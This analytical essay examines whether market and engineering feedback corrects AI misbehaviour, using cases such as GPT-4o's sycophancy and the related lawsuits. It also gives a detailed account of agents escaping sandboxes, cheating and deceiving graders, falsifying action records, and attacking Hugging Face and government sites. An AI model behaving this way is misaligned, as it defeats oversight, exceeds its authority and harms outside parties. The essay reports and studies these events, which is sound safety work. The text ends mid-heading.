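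Customers may also want to keep a mildly sycophantic model, as most people did in the experiments on flattery. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Users protested. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". By 10 August Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying customers regained access to it. He admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

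In April, three days of complaints persuaded OpenAI to abandon an update that flattered users, but in August it restored a model with a reputation for flattery in response to another three days of complaints.

Many of the people who protested had reasonable motives. Some had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others missed GPT-4o's warmth, which differs from sycophancy because a warm friend can still disagree. But OpenAI could not bring back the warmth without the rest of the model. That weekend the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online. The analysis found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or false claims to users who seemed to believe them, often while assuring the users that they were not crazy.

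A model is harder to replace when customers are attached to it. Platformer recommended that companies give users at least several months to move to a new model, except where the old one risks catastrophic harm. That would be considerate, but it would also keep a mildly misaligned model in use longer.

### Retirement

OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. It announced on 29 January that it would remove the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Some tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models and still offered GPT-4o for the time being.

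The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's appeal because after August 2025 only paying customers could choose it, and a newer model was available to them. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. That is still a small minority, so most customers were evidently willing to switch to another model, regardless of what they had said in August.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about nine and a half months after the rollback, without having repaired the model's remaining sycophancy. It gave falling use and better replacements as its reasons and did not mention sycophancy. Replacing old models quickly can remove a fault in this way without anyone intending it, provided the new model does not inherit the fault.

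OpenAI said that feedback from users who admired the old model had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Other users then complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Letting each customer choose a tone may satisfy both groups, but usage figures don't measure whether the new models give more honest advice, so researchers have to test that separately.

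### The lawsuits

Most of the families suing OpenAI blame GPT-4o as a whole, not just the April 2025 update that users mocked. Several of the deaths happened before that update was released or after it was rolled back. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide about two weeks before the update. Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose a month after the rollback. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

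The families allege that ChatGPT encouraged Raine's self-destructive thoughts, recommended a dangerous combination of drugs to Nelson, reinforced Soelberg's delusions and planned Wan's withdrawal from her medication. If even some of these allegations are true, the version that OpenAI restored could do much more damage than the public complaints had suggested.

Nelson's case also shows how a fault can look like an improvement to the user. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reported that, according to his parents, ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs but began to do so after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. He wanted the advice, so he had no reason to complain when he began to get it.

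OpenAI said that if any cause of Raine's death could be identified, it included his own "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In the Nelson and Wan cases, OpenAI pointed out that the model is no longer available. That may reassure current users, but it doesn't answer the charge that the correction came too late.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that lawyers for Wan's parents question OpenAI's priorities. They compare the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users cannot override, with its guidance on regulated medical advice, which has lower authority. The lawyers wrote, "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

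Given the economics of repair, we would expect stricter limits on reciting novels than on giving health advice, because a publisher can prove fairly easily that a chatbot copied its book, while a patient's family may never see the conversation. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week, many of them sensibly, and a flat ban would harm them far more than a ban on reciting novels.

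Some of the other lawsuits are mainly about misuse. Families of people killed in a shooting at Florida State University say that ChatGPT helped the gunman. In October 2026 OpenAI replied that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accepted the second argument, people harmed by a misaligned chatbot could not rely on product liability law, which would remove one of the main pressures that optimists count on.

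### Where the cases stand

The number of private lawsuits has grown quickly. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits in California, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By June there were at least 18 cases. In October Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more, which it expects to join the others.

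A separate federal case over Soelberg's death also survived an early challenge. OpenAI had argued that the federal case duplicated a state court case over his mother's death, but the judge disagreed in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled only that the two cases could proceed at the same time and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

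Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. OpenAI's account of the April update suggests carelessness more than a plan, but the states may find other evidence.

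The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also propose to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. That would be a remarkable result for a consumer protection case, and a court would need a way to tell whether a model met the condition.

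On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the company could be held legally responsible. They may wait a long time, since Meta only agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children in August 2026, almost three years after more than 40 states sued it.

Companies can change their products in response to a lawsuit long before it ends. In August 2026, about a year after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The lawsuits very likely played a part. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, found that some of the protections did not work as intended, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

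Removing GPT-4o may not have ended the problem either. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Mathias's parents say ChatGPT led him towards dangerous ideas about death between January and April 2026. He died on 22 April, more than two months after GPT-4o was retired.

### Bing and Grok

Rude and offensive chatbots have embarrassed their makers more quickly than flattering ones. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within days, the chatbot had insulted and threatened users, and it told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

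Microsoft said on 15 February that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. The company also reported that 71% of the ratings for the chatbot's answers were thumbs-up. As with GPT-4o, the average rating barely reflected these problems. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, then relaxed the limit over the following weeks as it made changes.

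Limiting users' questions controls a chatbot's behavior without correcting it. In February 2024 Microsoft had to investigate disturbing replies from Copilot, the successor to its Bing chatbot, and blamed them on users who had deliberately worked around Copilot's safety systems.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". Its replies were public, so people noticed at once. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and traced the behaviour to new instructions that had been active for 16 hours. They included matching the tone of the posts it answered and being engaging. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to put engaging the user above its own values, including when the user was an extremist.

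xAI removed the instructions, but within days its next model, Grok 4, was calling itself MechaHitler again. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident. xAI then changed Grok 4's instructions as well. Two months earlier, it had blamed another series of offensive replies on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to review such changes more strictly. Each fix dealt with the latest wording, but xAI's checks on new instructions evidently still let bad ones through.

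| Fault | Cause, as far as known | Who noticed | Time to repair | Kind of repair | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's threats and insults, 2023 | Long conversations; copying users' tone | Users and journalists | 10 days from launch | Limit on conversation length | Disturbing replies in 2024, which Microsoft blamed on users |
| GPT-4o's extreme flattery, April 2025 | Several training changes, including users' ratings | Testers, vaguely; then users | 3 days to new instructions, about 5 to full rollback | Previous version restored | Not in such an obvious form |
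| GPT-4o's milder sycophancy | Probably training on human approval | Researchers, some users, bereaved families | About 9½ months after the rollback | Model retired | Disputed |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | New instructions | Users | 16 hours | Instructions removed | A related fault within days |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Reward signal for one personality | Users and a safety researcher | Several months | Reward removed, data filtered; an instruction for the model already in training | Grew over several releases before the repair |

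### Why a list of repairs can mislead

Of these five faults, the three that made the company look ridiculous or dangerous in public took ten days or less to repair. The other two took longer and involved habits that many users liked or hardly noticed. This pattern fits the sceptics' argument, but five cases are too few to establish it, and they are not a random sample.

A table like this can include only faults that someone has noticed. A company that repairs every fault that becomes public will have a perfect record, whether its models have no other faults or 500. We can learn from case reports how companies respond to problems they know about, but not how many problems remain unknown, however many reports we collect.

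Even fewer cases lead to lawsuits, because someone has to suffer serious harm, a relative has to find the conversations, and a lawyer has to think the case worth bringing.

Engineers seldom announce faults that they find in testing and fix before release, so a list of public failures also leaves out these successes and can make ordinary engineering look worse than it is. To estimate how many faults get through, researchers would have to examine a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody complained about, and they would still miss any faults they couldn't recognise.

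OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the April update, and their warning became public because the company published an account of its mistake. If the update had been a little less flattering, users might have kept liking it, OpenAI would have had no reason to publish the account, and the warning would probably have stayed inside the company.

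## Agent failures in 2026 and how they came to light

A more serious warning did stay inside OpenAI for over two months in 2026. In late May, one of the company's teams saw AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching parts of the internet that OpenAI had blocked. The agents kept doing it, and in July hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

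OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the attack, and outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. We can therefore follow this fault through the correction loop almost day by day.

### An impossible test

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes and, to measure the models' full ability, switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using them for hacking.

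Many of the tasks probably had no solution. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. The agents had large budgets and rarely gave up, so those with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Of the particular tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to customers in a version with more safeguards.

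### Warnings in May, June and July

The agents had started communicating during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in a service that supplied software to all of them: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. An OpenAI team noticed at about that time.

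On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it failed. Staff then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and started a clean copy. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again and had set up new message boards.

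The fault had appeared at least three times, and staff had traced it to the agents. But OpenAI treated it as a software flaw, so it repaired the service and did not change the models. It had trained some of the new agents during the weeks when the old message board was running, so deleting the old messages did not remove what those agents had learned. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

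### Who noticed the attack

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access to several groups of machines. They copied private data, passwords and source code.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they wanted to help their "peers" and thought the results would be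 useful. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join, according to the online version of the report.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its security software, a system that uses a language model to separate serious signals from noise. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had already faded because a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they stopped, so luck may have limited the damage.

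Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed an attack on the company to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model it used. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not tell a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open model on its own computers instead.

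According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over parts of the company's own research systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

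Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack in about two days, while OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's quick response supports the case for trusting ordinary engineering, because the company had strong reasons to look for intruders and could find one without a theory of misalignment. But it could not trace the intrusion to a model without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI made the connection while investigating a separate attack on its own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer.

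### Cheating a grader that did not exist

The companies and the investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

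OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to know how the grader worked, because the agents had already found a way to calculate the flags two days before the attack. The agents held back from submitting those flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect a grader that would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

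These agents expected someone to check their work, and they responded by studying how to deceive the checker. This makes it harder for ordinary engineering to rely on the obvious fix for cheating, which is to check the work more carefully. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small successful trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people.

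OpenAI found the likely origin of the behaviour when it reviewed the models' written reasoning from training. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received the reward. Cheating and attempts to get around the test environment's limits became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The behaviour grew because training rewarded it and nobody was looking for it.

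Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their chances on their own task in order to collect information for the others, which doesn't fit a simple picture of agents chasing their own scores. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those with little budget left to volunteer. OpenAI thinks the cooperation spread from training with an official tool for teamwork. Customers want agents that work together and keep trying when a task is hard, so the company had a commercial reason to train both qualities that made the attack possible.

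The evidence about causes comes mainly from OpenAI. The company set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned repairs would work, and it could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where noted. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

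METR called for broader independent investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms of this one with OpenAI. Those investigations would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the investigators' findings wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

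### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites during the summer, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). One incident, on 18 June, involved a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system for older people. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

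| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When others learned of it | Who noticed or first reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents exchange notes and reach the internet during training | From 12 May | About 26 May | August | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | OpenAI |
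| OpenAI's agents take over its shared software service | 26 June–4 July | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | August | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents take over parts of its research systems | 9–19 July | 19 July | August | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| An OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

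No customer found any of these faults. At least six of the seven incidents happened while developers were training or testing models, which customers cannot observe. User complaints can prompt a developer to fix a flattering chatbot, but in these cases the first person able to notice the problem was either the developer or a victim who might never have bought the developer's products.

The Medicare case is the most worrying for anyone who expects victims to detect and report agent failures. Hugging Face is a technology company with good security, and it caught the agents in about two days. An organisation with weaker security depends on the developer to find and report the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a broad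 review that began with the Hugging Face attack. Some of those organisations may have noticed the activity themselves, and much of it may have been trivial, but the seven well-known incidents are clearly a small part of the total.

### Repairing the security and repairing the model

OpenAI began with ordinary incident response, much of which any company would have done after a break-in by human attackers. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, rebuilt the affected systems, reduced internet access, and by 25 July had stopped all use and training of the research model.

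OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring, a form of dedicated safety work. The monitors check its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and had concentrated on agents that its own staff used for coding. OpenAI has now added monitors to training and testing. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote about their plans openly, but OpenAI improved its methods after learning what this attack looked like, so a monitor designed in June might have done worse.

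Security staff found the break-ins and would have closed the holes as ordinary engineering work, without any interest in alignment. They had already closed holes on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another way out within two days. OpenAI did not learn that its training had rewarded this behaviour until it searched the training records for misalignment.

Since then OpenAI has promised to detect and discourage cheating throughout training, but it is still uncertain whether this removes the tendency to cheat. OpenAI has better evidence for a simpler measure, running the models with the software and standing instructions that customers get. In early experiments, this could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

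A reduction of that size is valuable, but it comes more from changing the model's circumstances than from changing the model. It may also overstate the benefit when agents can recruit one another. If 20% of 50,000 agents would attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 10,000 to 100, but those 100 might recruit others. In July a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. Better instructions should also make the other agents less willing to join, but testing one agent at a time cannot show how a large group will behave.

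### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies also stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused pre-release reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

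These pauses followed accidents, so they were plainly engineering feedback. But a company that wanted only to protect its network could have moved the work to a safer one. Pausing the training makes more sense if the company also doubts what the training is teaching. Fear of lawsuits and regulators may also have contributed.

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. It announced this on 23 October.

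The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research said that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

The clearest success for dedicated safety work was OpenAI's decision to drop its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company made the decision after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released its flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, but this time it gave up a release that would presumably have made money.

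The tests found the fault, but OpenAI might not have acted on the result without the summer's accidents. After July, the company knew how much damage an agent could do by exceeding its authority, and the memory of a public disaster probably made managers more willing to act.

### Did customers leave?

There is little sign that they did. In August, The Business Times put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a much higher figure, citing unnamed sources. If both were right and measured the same thing, revenue grew by up to 75% in less than seven weeks. That is so fast that one figure may be wrong, or the two may measure different things.

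Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so new sales could have hidden the loss of customers who disapproved of the attack. OpenAI's customers also had no direct reason to leave, because the incident did not affect their data or the products they used. Most of the harm fell on Hugging Face, and economists expect markets to do little to correct harm to third parties. It would be unfair to blame customers for not punishing OpenAI over a fault that did not affect them.

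### Accidents as cheap lessons

FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, takes a hopeful view of these events. It compares the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in his code made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

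Administrators who mostly did not know one another worked through the night to stop the worm. Within weeks, Carnegie Mellon University had the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), where people could report attacks and get help. The worm was a mild warning because it was an accident that began within the country and had motives people could understand, and it prepared the country for deliberate attacks.

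FAI borrows the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex, with parts that affect one another so quickly, that serious accidents are bound to happen even under excellent management. He thought society might have to redesign or abandon such technologies. FAI replies that society can also accept the accidents and learn from them.

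Some of the record fits this hopeful view. The attack did limited damage, and it led to better monitoring, a long public account and repairs to software that other companies use. Excellent management would have stopped it, though OpenAI's description of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents sounds like one of Perrow's accidents. OpenAI's staff had seen the notes, the internet access and the takeover of the shared service before 11 July. Those incidents did even less damage than the attack, but the company did not learn enough from them to prevent it.

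The institutions may also develop too slowly. CERT began with four part-time workers, and when the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no equivalent team. FAI thinks the wider network took about 15 years to build, mainly because people had to learn to trust one another. It says we do not have that long with AI, and that companies still disclose incidents largely by choice. But FAI exaggerates one delay when it says the truth about the attack emerged weeks later at a conference. OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, though many details came out at the conference in August.

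A more important difference from the worm is that Morris's program could not invent a new method when administrators closed the holes it used, whereas OpenAI's agents did find new methods when blocked. Investigators could learn so much about the agents only because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and reasoned openly about what they were doing. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, but later agents may hide their plans better.

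### Getting used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan was more pessimistic about how organisations treat small failures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals in its booster rockets failed on an unusually cold morning. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle kept returning safely, so they gradually came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", and she did not think managers had knowingly broken the rules.

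Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressure behind such changes in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers want to save money and workers want to save effort, so both keep finding slightly quicker ways to do the job. Each change looks harmless, but together they move the work towards the limit of what is safe, and people may not discover that limit until they have crossed it.

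OpenAI's conduct before the attack looks a lot like this. Training continued after agents reached the internet in May. On 27 June staff let a run continue although they knew the agents were probing the network. Tests resumed two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over the shared service.

But the engineers Vaughan described repeatedly examined the damaged seals and persuaded themselves to accept them, while OpenAI's leaders apparently did not know enough about the message board to accept or reject it. The company's technical report gives no reason for the decision of 27 June. The staff on call may have felt pressure to keep an important test running, or they may have thought that agents in a hacking test would naturally try to hack things. The record shows that people tolerated warnings, but it does not show that they did so because of commercial pressure.

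OpenAI did stop more than once after the attack, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the opposite of what simple drift would predict. It has also written a rule that should make drift harder. When a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run.

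Such a rule is easiest to follow soon after a disaster. Suppose the monitors raise 40 severe alerts a month and 39 of them are harmless. Over a year, staff would deal with 468 false alarms and 12 real ones, and each pause would delay a valuable training run. They could reasonably ask for less sensitive monitors, or start dismissing alerts that look like the usual false alarms within five minutes. Either change might be sensible, but the shuttle engineers' decisions also seemed sensible.

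## Misbehaviour measured across successive models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If companies learn from such failures, each new model should misbehave less than the last on the same test, whereas if faults drift, misbehaviour rates should stay level or rise, or a fault should return in a different form.

Developers change their tests so often that few comparisons of misbehaviour across successive models exist. The most detailed one compares Astra with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which appeared on 26 June with the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Some of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. Astra did better than Sol on almost every misalignment test given to both, but much worse on one run by a government institute.

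### Where Astra improved

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of these tests. In one, the models did office work such as sending email and updating sales records, with vague instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes easy. Sol did something harmful nobody had asked for, such as making a payment or leaking data, in 18.8% of tasks, and Astra in 3.4%. By default, customers' agents get a policy on when to ask for approval. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so customers would notice a smaller improvement than the first figures suggest.

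Another test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag on a nearby server that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on imitations of this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks.

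OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and used an automated monitor to check for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

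| Misbehaviour | Sol | Astra | Who ran the test | Would a customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome in office work, without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | OpenAI | Often |
| Trying to get round a warning or block | 64% | 19% | OpenAI | Sometimes |
| Attacking a planted server | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI | No |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% | OpenAI | No |
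| Falsifying data labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research | Rarely |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI | Sometimes |
| Completing a simulated attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% | AI Security Institute | No |

OpenAI built the warning test after it had finished training Astra, so the fall from 64% to 19% is better evidence of a general improvement than a fall on a test used in training would be.

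### Where Astra got worse

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its test on real accidents, including one of its own. In July 2026 it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol.

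For the new test, AISI gave agents a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and everything else the agents saw when they used their tools. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

The test measured how often an agent, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack by slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The GPT-5.5 result comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra invented identities to deceive developers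 and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for permission makes an agent safer only if a person reads the request.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In what seems to be an earlier round of the same test, which OpenAI describes in the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked in 2 of 500. This supports the optimists, because any engineering team can write a clearer instruction, provided it knows what to forbid.

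### Why two similar tests disagree

OpenAI's test with a planted server and AISI's simulation both gave an agent a very hard hacking problem and an improper way around it. Astra never took the improper way in OpenAI's test, but took it more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation.

Greater skill could explain part of the rise. Suppose both models tried to attack in 40% of AISI's runs, but Sol succeeded in one attempt out of six and Astra in three out of four. Their rates of completed attacks would then be 6.7% and 30%, close to the real figures, even though Astra was no more willing to attack. Astra is more skilled. In another AISI test, on a well-defended simulated company network, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI also found that Astra engaged in several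 kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the earlier models, so skill probably doesn't explain all of the rise.

OpenAI had also spent the summer studying the Hugging Face attack, so it would be natural for the company to make more progress in reducing behaviour that resembled the attack than in stopping models from tricking volunteer programmers into accepting bad code.

Astra may also have attacked because it guessed that the internet was fake. It often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when the environment really is fake, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence about its behaviour in real use. AISI was still investigating when OpenAI published the card. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described part of a real environment as simulated before acting, so a model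 that attacks only when it believes nothing is real could still attack real systems.

### How a falling rate can mislead

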